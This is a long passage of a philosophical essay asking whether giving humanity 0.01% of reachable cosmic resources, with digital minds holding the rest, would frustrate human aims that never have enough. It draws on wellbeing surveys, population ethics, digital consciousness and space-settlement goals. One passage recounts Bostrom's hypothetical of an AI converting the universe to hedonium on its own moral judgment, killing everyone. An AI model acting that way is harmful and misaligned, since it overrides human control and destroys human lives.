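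The trend can't continue for everyone, because anyone who starts above 67 would go off the top of the scale. The line must flatten somewhere, unless future technology makes possible states too good for today's scale, and the more it flattens, the better the small share looks. The effect is also small. Killingsworth and colleagues note that a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache in the 2010 data. These comparisons are also between people in the same economy. If the rich are happier partly because they are richer than their neighbors, making everybody richer won't produce the same gain.

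What money buys may matter more than the shape of the line relating income to well-being. In the 2021 data, people's sense of control over their own lives accounted statistically for 74% of that link. A small share of a very rich world could presumably give everyone plenty of control over their own life, so this part of the benefit looks like something people can have enough of. In any case, an aim can be insatiable without affecting its holder's mood. For example, a missionary may feel no happier with a billion converts than with a million, but still think a billion far better.

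### Larger populations

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to studying aims of that kind. It reports nine online experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, on whether people think a population is better for being larger or happier. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, neither happy nor unhappy, and rated how adding one person would change its value. The scale ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. On average, they rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.06, an extremely unhappy person at 3.08, and a neutral person at 4.23.

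This counts against the view, popular among philosophers, that creating a happy person is morally neutral. But it doesn't show that people want as many happy people as possible, because adding a happy person to a world of neutral lives raises the average as well as the total. Someone who cares only about the average would also approve. Other experiments in the series separated the average from the total, and participants cared about both. They cared about the average so much that they preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the better total grew stronger.

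A linear aim requires a second billion happy people to matter as much as the first billion, which is much more than a preference for one extra person. Caviola and colleagues cite older research that casts doubt on whether people respond this way. When researchers asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, the answers were roughly the same. The economist Dean Spears had also asked people to compare a population of 10 billion with one of "many more". Only 46% thought the larger population better if everyone had an excellent life, and 35% if everyone had a good life. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so they may have been thinking of a crowded Earth, although the question was about happy people with enough room.

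Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised the experiments' statistics but thought some results appeared contradictory and framing effects were hard to avoid. In the related *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding about adding happy and unhappy people, and expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose from.

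Whether people want life to spread into space is a separate question. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that researchers asked people what mix of happy and unhappy lives would make them willing to press a button that created a new world. The average answer was about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. People who insist on that ratio may be wary of filling the galaxies with life, but the Center says that studies asking directly about settling space would still be helpful. People who do want more happy lives may not mind whether those lives are human or digital.

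### The abundance argument

Surveys ask about aims one at a time, but how much an aim matters in a rich world depends on what it competes with. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example that shows how a weak linear aim can come to direct almost all of a person's spending. Suppose that x dollars of ordinary comforts are worth √x to someone, and that every dollar they spend on simulated copies of themselves is worth 0.025. An extra dollar of comforts is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x is 400. Someone with $400 or less therefore spends everything on comforts and nothing on copies. Someone with $10,000 spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies, and someone with $100 million spends all but $400 on copies. (The dollar figures are only for illustration.)

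Weakening the aim delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If copies are worth a tenth as much, spending on them starts at $40,000 instead of $400, but every dollar beyond that still goes to them.

Forethought also suggests that people with linear aims could end up with most of the resources, even if they are few. They have more to gain from risky ventures with high rewards, and might trade a secure holding near Earth for a larger and less certain one far away. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people who care about the distant future as much as the present save more, so their wealth tends to grow faster. But this process may be too slow to matter if people settle the most important questions about the future early.

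The behavior of today's richest people doesn't fit the abundance argument very well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* puts total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion. At a 5% real return, billionaires could give away $800 billion a year without reducing the principal, but they give about $50 billion, or around 6% of that income. Forethought sees little correlation today between how rich people are and what proportion they give, and suggests it may even be negative within rich countries.

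The 6% figure is evidence against the hope that abundance will make people generous, which is how Forethought uses it. It is much weaker evidence about non-satiable aims in general, because such aims needn't be charitable. A billionaire who spends a fortune on a rocket company in the hope of settling Mars isn't giving anything away, and neither is one who wants to found a dynasty or own more companies than a rival. Billionaires presumably don't consume anything close to the remaining $750 billion a year. They reinvest much of it, and the figures don't show whether that is because they always want more or because they have run out of things to buy.

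Forethought's essay on moral public goods raises another difficulty. When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely change the share of their income they give. They seem to set aside a fixed fraction for good causes, whatever it buys. If people treat all their large aims this way, growing wealth won't shift their spending towards the aim with the slowest diminishing returns. A person who gives 6% today would still give 6% if they were a million times richer. But the observation is about how donors respond to better charities, and people who suddenly became a million times richer might well reconsider their budgets.

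We also can't tell how much someone would lose under policy C just from knowing that they spend a fixed fraction on a cause. Let x be what a person spends on comforts and g what they spend on the cause. If the value of their life is x^0.94 × g^0.06, they will always spend 6% on the cause. They will do the same if the value is the logarithm of that quantity, because both formulas rank every possible budget in the same order. By the first formula, value is proportional to resources, so the small share, which is one 10,000th of the resources, is worth only 0.01% as much as the whole. By the second, it is worth half as much as the whole when the world is 100 million times as rich.

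The opposite pattern of spending is just as ambiguous. For the person described earlier, comfort makes up 99% of what matters, on the curve 1 − 1/W, and the largest possible collection of galaxies makes up the other 1%. With 100 million times today's resources, this person would spend about 99.9% of them on galaxies, because they would already have nearly all the comfort they could use. Yet the small share would still be worth about 99% as much to them as the whole. The abundance argument is about what people would do with extra resources, and people can spend heavily on an aim that matters little to them simply because nothing else is left to buy.

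### How many people it would take

The objection's first premise is true if even one person has a non-satiable aim, and it would be very surprising if nobody among eight billion did. It takes more people to bring the small share's score below 90%. Suppose some people have linear aims that only human-held resources can serve, so that policy C gives them 0.01% of what policy A would, and everyone else gets practically all they want from either policy. If each person counts equally and policy A scores 100% for everybody, policy C's average score is about 90% when one person in ten has such an aim and about 99% when one in a hundred does.

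Milder aims also lower the average. In a world 100 million times as rich, a person with logarithmic utility would value the share half as much as the whole. If one person in five were like this, the average would fall to 90%. Such people would lower it much less if humans could draw on all the reachable stars.

The 8 to 39% who picked the top prize and the 29% who wanted to live forever include everyone who thinks that more is at least slightly better. Probably only a small part of them would value the second billion years, or the second billion galaxies, as much as the first. The surveys therefore give little reason to think that one person in ten has a linear aim about their own life, and almost no indication of how many have linear aims about a people, a faith or the future of civilization.

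Counting people equally may also be the wrong test for an agreement between humans and digital minds. Such an agreement needs the support of whoever holds power at the time. If Forethought is right that savers and risk-takers come to own most of what there is, a group far smaller than one in ten people could block it.

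## Ethical views that count every good life

A total utilitarian's aim is linear, because on that view a world with twice as many equally good lives is twice as good. If a small share for humanity frustrated every linear aim, it would frustrate this one too.

Giving humanity a small share doesn't frustrate a total utilitarian's aims, because digital minds would be producing well-being. Suppose they get a thousand times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and call the total under policy A, where humans keep everything, 1. Policy B, where super-beneficiaries get everything, is then worth 1,000, and policy C, where humans get 0.01%, is worth 999.9. A human total utilitarian would therefore think C is 99.99% as good as the best outcome and would, if anything, prefer humans to have less.

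This aim is impersonal, meaning that it is fulfilled no matter who brings the result about or who owns the resources. An agent-relative aim refers to its holder, as when a philanthropist wants to be the one who creates as many good lives as possible. One test is how the person would feel if strangers achieved the same result in a distant galaxy. A total utilitarian, who wants as many good lives as possible to exist, would be just as pleased, but the philanthropist would not.

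So the objection's second premise is false for the total utilitarian, because what digital minds do with the other 99.99% does serve the aim. But an impersonal aim is still met only if somebody brings about the result, and some people who want as many good lives as possible don't expect digital minds to provide them.

### Doubts about digital consciousness

One such person agrees with the total utilitarian about ethics but disagrees about a factual question, because they think no computer can feel anything. In their view, policy C leaves 99.99% of the universe without anyone who can feel, so it is only 0.01% as good as policy A.

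They have to be extremely sure of it. Let *p* be the probability that digital minds are conscious, and *k* the number of times more well-being they would then get from the same resources than humans do. If policy A is worth 1, the expected value of policy C is

0.0001 + 0.9999*pk*,

which is greater than 1 whenever *pk* is greater than 1. If *k* is 1,000, a probability just above 0.1% is enough to make C better than A. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that digital minds are conscious should expect C to be about ten times as good as A. That is a gamble, of course. At 1%, policy C has a 99% chance of producing only a ten-thousandth of the well-being that policy A would, and a cautious person could reasonably refuse it. But someone who refuses for that reason dislikes risk, and isn't simply adding up the good in each outcome.

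Doubting that digital minds are conscious may not be enough either. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but note that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a system might have moral status because it pursues goals intelligently, whether or not it feels anything. The sceptic must therefore also hold the ethical view that only conscious beings count.

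If the sceptic is right about both, nobody would benefit from the 99.99%, so there would be no reason to hand it over even if every human aim were satiable. That would be a more serious objection to the small-share proposal than that it leaves humans unsatisfied, but it has little to do with aims that never have enough.

### Counting only human lives

Other people accept that digital minds would be conscious and happy but still count only human lives. They give policy C a low score because of what they value, so no discovery about consciousness would change that score. If the value is linear, policy C is again worth 0.01% of policy A.

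A mild preference for humans doesn't have this effect. In the formula above, *p* can also be the weight someone gives to a unit of digital well-being relative to a unit of human well-being. With a weight of 1% and an efficiency of 1,000, policy C is still about ten times as good as policy A. The objection returns only if someone discounts digital well-being by a factor larger than the efficiency advantage of digital minds, or excludes it altogether.

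People may count only human lives for different reasons. Some may believe that human lives have a special value that everyone ought to recognize. Their aim is still impersonal, since they would be delighted if digital minds devoted their galaxies to supporting humans, though digital minds would have little reason to do so. Others may think that they should favor humans simply because they are human. Shulman and Bostrom describe an agent-relative view of this kind, on which a community or species may favor its own members over outsiders who matter just as much, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Anyone who reasons this way has to accept that digital minds are equally entitled to favor digital minds, which makes it harder to object to digital minds getting 99.99%.

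Shulman and Bostrom urge caution about both positions, because people once used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They also quote a principle from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that two minds have the same moral status if they work in the same way and have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A view that counts only biological humans violates this principle, because it excludes a computer emulation of a human brain.

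A view that counts all *humanlike* lives can respect it, but then the small share's score depends on how many digital minds resemble us. Shulman and Bostrom expect enormous variety, with some digital minds differing from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. They also imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, 120 times as much life. At that rate, if digital minds used just 1% of their share to run humanlike minds, policy C would contain about 20% more humanlike life than a policy A in which everyone stayed biological. If humans under policy A also moved into computers, C would contain only about 1% as much humanlike life as A. That is still a hundred times more than 0.01%, but far below 90%.

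### Digital minds that waste their share

Someone can also count digital well-being fully and expect digital minds to produce very little of it. Michael Dickens raises a worry of this kind in *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?* (2025). Dickens assumes that the value of welfare is roughly linear and that the human species has no special importance. The best possible universe would then be full of beings much happier than humans, which Dickens calls Welfareans. Dickens guesses that only a few eccentrics will spend resources creating them, and that the future will therefore be less than 1% as good as it could have been.

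One reason to take this seriously, according to Forethought, is that the best uses of resources may be far better than almost any others, so a universe of free and happy beings could still miss most of the value available. In Forethought's simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and an exceptionally good one about 0.48. Because the factors are multiplied, a society that does well on four of them can still lose nearly all the value by doing very badly on the fifth.

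*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought essay, examines more carefully how much better the best uses might be. The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't settle this, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, such as working cars. The evidence about experiences is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some indication that pleasure does too. Most of us would also prefer ten years as good as our best moments to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with neutral years otherwise. The essay is agnostic about whether the best uses are a thousand times better than other likely ones, which seems right.

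Even if they are, that alone doesn't count against the small share. Suppose humans would achieve a fraction *h* of the best possible value per unit of resources, and digital minds a fraction *d*. Policy C is then worth 0.0001 + 0.9999*d*/*h* times as much as policy A. If both groups waste 99% of what they have, the two policies are equally good. The objection holds only if digital minds would do much worse than humans. If humans achieved 10% and digital minds 0.1%, for example, C would be worth about 1% of A. Dickens is pessimistic about humans too, so his pessimism is no reason to give them a larger share.

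There are some reasons to expect digital minds to do worse. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which owners copy digital minds until wages fall to the cost of running them, and delete each one as soon as a better version appears. But humans could set up such an economy with their own resources too, and digital minds in charge of their own share would have an obvious reason to avoid it. The argument depends on the belief that humans would be better stewards, which looks poorly supported without some account of why they would be.

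If digital minds filled part of the universe with suffering, policy C could be worse than an empty universe. A larger human share would help only in proportion to its size, while a rule against creating miserable minds would help far more. Shulman and Bostrom want such a rule in any agreement, even if it leaves humans somewhat worse off, because humans can thrive without producing extremely bad lives.

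### Is ethical value linear in resources?

Someone who counts only human lives, or expects nothing good from digital minds, has to get everything they want from the human share. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, they get 0.01% of what they want. But if additional good lives add less and less value, two million galaxies might be nearly as good as 20 billion.

The main argument for linearity is that the value of good done here shouldn't depend on what is happening in distant galaxies. Philosophers call this property separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it to mean that when we compare two populations, we can ignore any group of people who would exist, and be equally well off, in either case. If we settle identical galaxies one after another, and the value of each doesn't depend on the others, then each adds as much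 value as the first, so *n* galaxies have *n* times the value of one.

Separability is compatible with diminishing returns within a life. Prioritarians, for instance, think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. They transform each person's well-being with a curve that flattens as it rises, then add up the results. A second happy year may therefore add less value to a life than the first did, but the value of a happy person's life doesn't depend on how many other happy people there are.

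Without separability, the quality of life in ancient societies or alien civilizations could affect what is best to do today, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls absurd. This objection seems persuasive for well-being, but less so for other things people value. A person who cares about the variety of human cultures may think that a second galaxy exactly like the first adds little, so what the first galaxy contains matters to them. Separability gives this person no reason to change their mind, because it assumes their view is false.

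The large-background argument doesn't assume separability. Take average utilitarians, who judge a world by its average well-being. Suppose that *N* individuals with average well-being *c* will exist whatever we do, and that we can add *n* people with well-being *w*. The average rises by

*n*(*w* − *c*)/(*N* + *n*),

which is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *c*)/*N* when *N* is much larger than *n*. Twice as many people then make nearly twice as much difference, so in practice the average utilitarian has a linear aim.

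Tarsney and Thomas show how this can matter in a choice between raising the well-being of 10 billion people from 1 to 2 and adding new people with well-being 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarians prefer to raise existing people's well-being, however many people they could add. But if a vast background population has average well-being of zero, they prefer to add people once they can add more than about seven billion. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other views, including some that give weight to equality.

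Whether the background is large enough is a factual question. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion wild mammals alive at any time and a tenth of them dying each year for 66 million years. That is enormous compared with today's human population, but even all the animals that have ever lived on Earth are a negligible background compared with the population at stake in dividing up the universe. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that a spacefaring civilization could support 10⁵² lives, and even 0.01% of that is 10⁴⁸.

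For this purpose, the argument depends on aliens. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If civilizations are scattered evenly through it, more than 99% of them lie beyond our influence. If each comparable region also contains as much value as ours could, and the value of the universe is the logarithm of the total, the small share adds 0.01003% of what the whole reachable universe would add. That is almost the same as if value were linear in the total. But Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this background than in the one made up of mammals, because nobody has found any aliens.

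The large-background argument also fails for many of the people who would need it to make the objection. Someone who counts only human lives must also leave animals and aliens out of the background. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, far fewer than even a small share of the reachable universe could support, so a curved human-only view stays curved. People who think only biological beings are conscious may still have a large background, but only if there are enough biological aliens.

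Those who want to keep a curved view could also ignore everything outside their causal future, the part of the world that their actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in an earlier version of their paper, object that this abandons the ideal of making the world as a whole better. They also show that it can put people with identical values in conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben are average utilitarians who each consider only the future. Ann first chooses between creating one person with well-being 0, who will be dead by the time Ben chooses, and one with well-being −1, who will live later. Ben then chooses between creating three people with well-being 5 and one with well-being 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that person and create the one at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will have to count that person, so he will get a higher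 average by creating the three at 5, and Ann's average will be 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### Views with an upper bound

Most people would surely prefer a guaranteed utopia in our solar system to a tiny chance of something far larger, which counts against linear views. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that one way to respect this intuition is to add up everyone's well-being and then apply a function that always rises but never exceeds some limit. This also avoids the conclusion that a large enough prize justifies any sacrifice, however small the chance of winning it.

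If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, a large enough background makes the view linear again. Defenders of the small share are better served by a version that limits the value of the *difference* that people from Earth can make. Suppose a utopia in one solar system gets halfway to the limit, and *x* of them get *x*/(*x* + 1) of the way. With 0.01% of the 10²² stars within reach, humans would have 10¹⁸ stars and fall short of the limit by about one part in 10¹⁸. For someone who counts only human lives in this way, policy C is almost as good as possible.

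Oddly, a view that limits the difference we make can favor an option with a worse chance of reaching a good total, which Forethought describes as a violation of stochastic dominance. Suppose distant aliens have produced either 0 or 1 unit of well-being, each equally likely, and we count our own contribution only up to 3 units. One project adds 3 units in either case, for a total of 3 or 4. Another adds 4.1 units if the aliens produced nothing and 2.1 if they produced 1, for a total of 4.1 or 3.1. The second project has at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. But the limit counts its 4.1 units as only 3, so its average score is 2.55, below the first project's 3.

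Suffering is a harder problem, because a hell ten times larger does seem about ten times worse, even if a utopia ten times larger isn't ten times better. If good has an upper limit and suffering doesn't, even a tiny chance of filling the stars with misery outweighs everything good that humans might achieve, and the view may imply that extinction would be better. Treating good and bad symmetrically helps only partly. Forethought considers a view that gives them separate limits and counts a utopia the size of a solar system as at least halfway to the limit on good. If a civilization spread across all 10²² reachable stars and one part in 10²² of it went bad, that solar system's worth of misery would be enough to cancel half the value of everything else. Subtracting bad from good before applying the limit avoids this, but then, if the good and bad elsewhere exactly balanced, one extra utopia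 could turn a universe with a million galaxies of misery from worthless into nearly ideal.

These are serious problems for a complete theory of what makes the universe better. They are less damaging to the modest claim that humanity would lack little with two million galaxies, since most of the problems arise from gambles and misery. Some people who care only about human lives will value those lives in proportion to their number, but neither separability nor the large-background argument shows that ethics requires them to.

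A person who is unsure which view is right must also decide how to compare the value each assigns to a future. Suppose they count only human lives and give equal credence to a linear view and a bounded one. If they assume that the best future is equally valuable on both views, policy C scores about 50%. If they assume instead that the first solar-system utopia is equally valuable on both, the linear view has vastly more at stake, and the score falls to almost exactly 0.01%. Forethought argues against the first assumption. Astronomers in the 1920s learned that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, and under that assumption the discovery should have reduced the linear view's influence by the same factor. This seems absurd, but there is no agreed alternative. A person with even modest credence in a linear human-only view may therefore think the small share is nearly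 perfect or nearly worthless, depending on how they compare the two views.

### The Milky Way preserve

Some critics think the human share is too large. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that discovers what is morally right and acts on it. If the right thing is to maximize pleasure, the AI might convert the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate pleasure as efficiently as possible, and everyone would probably die. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that humans keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, while the AI converts the rest. This would achieve almost as much good "in fractional terms". Bostrom is inclined to prefer this compromise and thinks doing so is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

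Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, asks us to imagine Bostrom setting the final bit of the AI's program. One setting creates hedonium everywhere, and the other spares the Milky Way. Everything outside the Milky Way is the same in both cases, so Häggström argues that it can't affect the morality of the choice. By sparing the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström thinks this would be far worse than every immoral act ever committed on Earth. Defending it on the grounds that the Milky Way is a small fraction of the universe is, for Häggström, like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits to sharing Bostrom's preference for sparing the Milky Way, but doesn't see how to reconcile it with placing great weight on morality.

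This complaint applies far more strongly to Policy C, which gives humans two million galaxies instead of one. At Häggström's rate, that would mean about 2 × 10⁵¹ fewer happy lives.

The best answer is that the fraction matters when the outcome is uncertain. The missing 0.01% is still a loss to a total utilitarian, who would value policy C the same as a gamble with a 99.99% chance of policy B and a 0.01% chance of nothing. Suppose the alternative to a peaceful and lasting agreement is a future with nothing of value. If sparing a share for humans makes that agreement even 0.02 percentage points more likely, it creates more happy lives than it gives up. If the human share were only the Milky Way, an increase of more than one in 20 billion would be enough. A utilitarian can therefore support the human share because they care about the absolute numbers.

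This answer doesn't work in Häggström's example, where the choice is between two certain outcomes and nobody needs persuading. There, separability supports Häggström's position. A bounded view would make the last galaxy worth very little, but it has all the problems described above. One could also say that it is wrong to kill people for the sake of a greater total. Shulman and Bostrom note that many non-utilitarian theories don't require us to give away everything we own, and forbid taking what belongs to others. These principles would protect the people alive today and the planet they live on, but it is hard to see how they could justify giving those people a galaxy that nobody has visited.

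Bostrom's remark about great weight is easier to defend than the choice itself. A billionaire who gives away everything except a comfortable house places great weight on helping others, although selling the house would save more lives. Someone who could have kept 20 billion galaxies for humanity and keeps one has made a much larger sacrifice. Häggström is addressing a different question, how much good the last galaxy could have done, and is right about that. Bostrom partly concedes this by allowing that someone who prefers the preserve doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else.

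Häggström's argument also implies that satisfying humans who want more than the small share loses more value. If humans took 10% instead of 0.01%, a total utilitarian would count the loss as a thousand times greater, and would accept the agreement only if it made a good future about ten percentage points more likely.

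## Expanding civilization and great collective projects

A total utilitarian doesn't mind who settles a distant galaxy, as long as the beings there live well. Many people who want civilization to spread through space care who the settlers are, but they rarely specify who or what they want to spread.

### What people want from expansion

The Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote the best-known line on the subject in a 1911 letter. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2003) quotes it as "Earth is the cradle of humanity but one cannot live in the cradle forever". The Russian version on the quotation website Quotewise, *Планета есть колыбель разума, но нельзя вечно жить в колыбели*, has a word meaning "reason" or "mind" where the English has "humanity". Tsiolkovsky can hardly have been thinking of digital minds, but they could fulfil the aim that reason leave the cradle, though not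 the aim that humanity leave it. Another 1911 letter, in *Pioneers of Rocket Technology Selected Works*, is about humans and predicts that mankind will eventually "extend its control to the entire solar system".

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, states its mission in the prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It aims to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and extend "the light of consciousness to the stars". It also wants "species-level redundancy", so that humans don't share the fate of the dinosaurs, and looks forward to a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization".

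A few settlements provide nearly all the protection against extinction that redundancy can offer. Suppose each self-sufficient settlement has a 10% chance of dying out in any century, independently of the others, and that survivors resettle the empty ones. With twenty settlements, the chance that all of them die out in the same century is one in 10²⁰. Over 100 trillion years, the risk is about one in 100 million. More settlements wouldn't help against a danger that could strike everywhere at once, such as a hostile power in control of the other 99.99% of resources. A larger share might help humans defend themselves against such a power, but that is a reason to want security, and the need for security isn't obviously endless.

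Spreading consciousness is an impersonal aim. If digital minds are conscious, they could spread consciousness to other stars with 9,999 times the resources humans would have under policy C, where humans keep 0.01%. Someone who wants only this therefore has no reason to prefer policy A, where humans keep everything. Someone who wants forests and animals on other worlds can't rely on digital minds in the same way, though humans could use their own share for that.

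The objection to the small share depends on people wanting *humans* to spread, and to go on spreading, which digital minds can't do for them. But many advocates of settling space want it as a means to something else. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), the physicist Gerard O'Neill rejected the orthodox view that the human race was close to its "ultimate size limits", and proposed building new habitats in space. When Omni magazine asked in 1979 why he took up the cause, he called his motives largely humanistic. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists and economists, had concluded that a growing population would have to accept a much more regulated life with less individual freedom. In 1971 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, quoted in the National Space Society's *The Big Idea*, thought a space program could revive faith in progress by showing that humanity's future had "no visible limits".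 A finite amount of space can relieve crowding, and a limit millions of light years away wouldn't trouble most people.

Even Musk's pay depends partly on finite targets. Fortune (2026) reports that one award of shares, potentially worth $600 billion or more, requires SpaceX to reach a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony of at least a million people to exist on Mars. But a pay contract has to set achievable targets, so the award doesn't show that Musk would be satisfied with a colony of that size.

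### How big the small share is

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. So 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about two billion times the power humanity uses now.

SpaceX hopes that civilization will reach "Kardashev Type II", which means capturing the whole output of its star. If human energy use grew tenfold every century, or about 2.3% a year, it would reach 0.01% of the Sun's output in roughly 930 years and all of it in roughly 1,330. People confined to the solar system with a 0.01% share could therefore increase their energy use at that rate for about nine centuries, but would miss the four further centuries of growth that the Sun's full output would allow.

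They needn't stay in the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), argue that a civilization already spread across many stars could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe with relative ease. Drawing on their work, Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are reachable. The small share would then be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ stars. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, that equals 1,000 to 100,000 Milky Ways, or half as many if the Milky Way has 200 billion stars, the figure in *A Map of the Universe*. If eight billion people divided the share equally, each would have at least 12,500 stars.

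Forethought's count of 10²² stars, which gives humans two million galaxies, is at the high end. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Ships would reach fewer because they are slower, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away as they travel. The distance a ship can eventually cover on a present-day map is proportional to its speed, so the number of stars it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. At half the speed of light, ships could reach only an eighth of the stars that a light signal could.

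The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so 0.01% of the highest is as many stars as 100% of the lowest. Someone who believes the lowest estimate might think humanity would have a magnificent future if it kept everything. If the highest estimate turned out to be correct, policy C would give humanity the same number of stars. This person may be sorry to miss the rest, but it would be odd for them to call that future miserable.

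A fixed amount could be far worse. If humans kept only Earth, anyone who wanted humans to spread would get nothing, however rich the rest of the universe became. The Milky Way would be enough for insurance and for everything in Tsiolkovsky's letter about the solar system. But ships travelling at nearly the speed of light could cross it in about 100,000 years, and then humans would have nowhere new to go.

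### Keeping the frontier open

Someone with a linear aim values each additional star as much as the last, so the vast size of the human share is no comfort to them. But someone who wants a "perpetually expanding" civilization may want there to always be somewhere new to settle, rather than as many stars as possible. Whether there is depends on the shape of the human share as well as its size.

Anything leaving today could travel at most about 16.6 billion light years, measured on a present-day map, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Suppose the human share is a ball centered on the Milky Way that contains 0.01% of the reachable volume. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the ball's radius is 4.6% of the maximum, or about 770 million light years. Fast ships would reach the edge in around 800 million years, and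 human expansion would end there. Under policy A, humans could still be reaching new galaxies tens of billions of years from now.

Now suppose the share is a narrow cone that starts here and stretches to the limit. A cone with 0.01% of the volume would cover a patch of sky about twenty times the area of the full Moon. Human ships could keep reaching new galaxies within it for about as long as under policy A, though they would find fewer at each distance. The cone should be nearly as good as the whole sky for someone who cares more about having an open frontier than about the size of the territory behind it.

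The ball is better for people who want humanity to remain a single civilization. Since cosmic expansion is accelerating, colonies in distant galaxies eventually lose touch with home. *A causal limit* gives a formula for when this happens:

*R*/*v* + *nR* = *R*ₘₐₓ.

Here *R* is the distance to the colony, *v* is the speed of the ships as a fraction of the speed of light, *R*ₘₐₓ is 16.6 billion light years, and *n* is the number of messages that the colony and home can send each other in turn, starting when the settlers arrive. For ships travelling at almost the speed of light, *n* = 1 gives a distance of 8.3 billion light years. Settlers who went further could never tell anyone at home that they had arrived. Half the maximum radius encloses an eighth of the volume, so this would be true in seven-eighths of the space that humans could settle under policy A. At the edge of the 770-million-light-year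 ball, *n* is about 20, enough for ten messages each way.

People who want to stay in contact indefinitely have even less use for a larger share. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) points out that a civilization that values being connected gains little from expanding further once it has settled the largest cluster of galaxies that gravity will hold together. Even on the lowest estimate, the small share contains about as many stars as a rich cluster.

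That leaves people who want the territory itself, including parts that nobody at home will ever hear from. John Maynard Keynes described a related state of mind in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (in Pecchi and Piga, eds., *Revisiting Keynes*, 2008). The "purposive" man, Keynes wrote, "does not love his cat, but his cat's kittens", and then only for the sake of *their* kittens. He seeks a "delusive immortality" for his actions by pushing his interest in them ever further into the future. This describes someone who values each settlement only as a base for the next, but not someone who wants distant settlements because people will enjoy living there. Keynes accepted that striving for others could remain reasonable after striving for oneself had stopped being so.

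### Projects that end and projects that don't

Construction of Cologne Cathedral began in 1248 and ended in 1880. It was then the tallest structure in the world until the Washington Monument overtook it in 1884. The cathedral itself had not changed, so people who had wanted it finished still had what they wanted, but anyone who had wanted Cologne to have the world's tallest structure no longer did.

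The Apollo program also had a finishing point, which was to land people on the Moon and bring them home. NASA's share of the US federal budget peaked at a little over 4% in the mid-1960s, when Apollo was its largest program. In today's money, Apollo cost about $280 billion, or about 0.25% of a year's world output. If the world were 100 million times as rich per human as it is today, and policy C made the average person 10,000 times as rich as today, humans could pay for about four million Apollo programs a year.

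It is hard to think of a project with a finishing point that the small share couldn't cover. An extreme example is a particle accelerator powerful enough to reach the Planck energy, where physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become important. A straight machine that added 100 million electronvolts per metre, about the rate proposed in ambitious current designs, would have to be around 13,000 light years long. It may be impossible to build, but it would fit inside the Milky Way, and humanity's share would include hundreds of other galaxies.

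A physicist who wanted ever higher energies after that would have a project with no end. The length of a straight accelerator is proportional to the energy it reaches, so someone with a ten-thousandth of the material can reach only a ten-thousandth of the energy. But physicists tend to think of energies in powers of ten. On that scale, policy C would lower the physicist's limit by four powers of ten, while the Planck energy is about fifteen above what the Large Hadron Collider reaches. How much this matters depends on whether there is anything left to discover at the energies policy C would put out of reach.

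Many other undertakings are a series of projects. A people might want to complete a project on the scale of a cathedral or the Apollo program every century for as long as the longest-lived stars shine, perhaps ten trillion years. That would be 100 billion projects, and even on the lowest estimate of humanity's small share, they could devote 1,000 stars to each.

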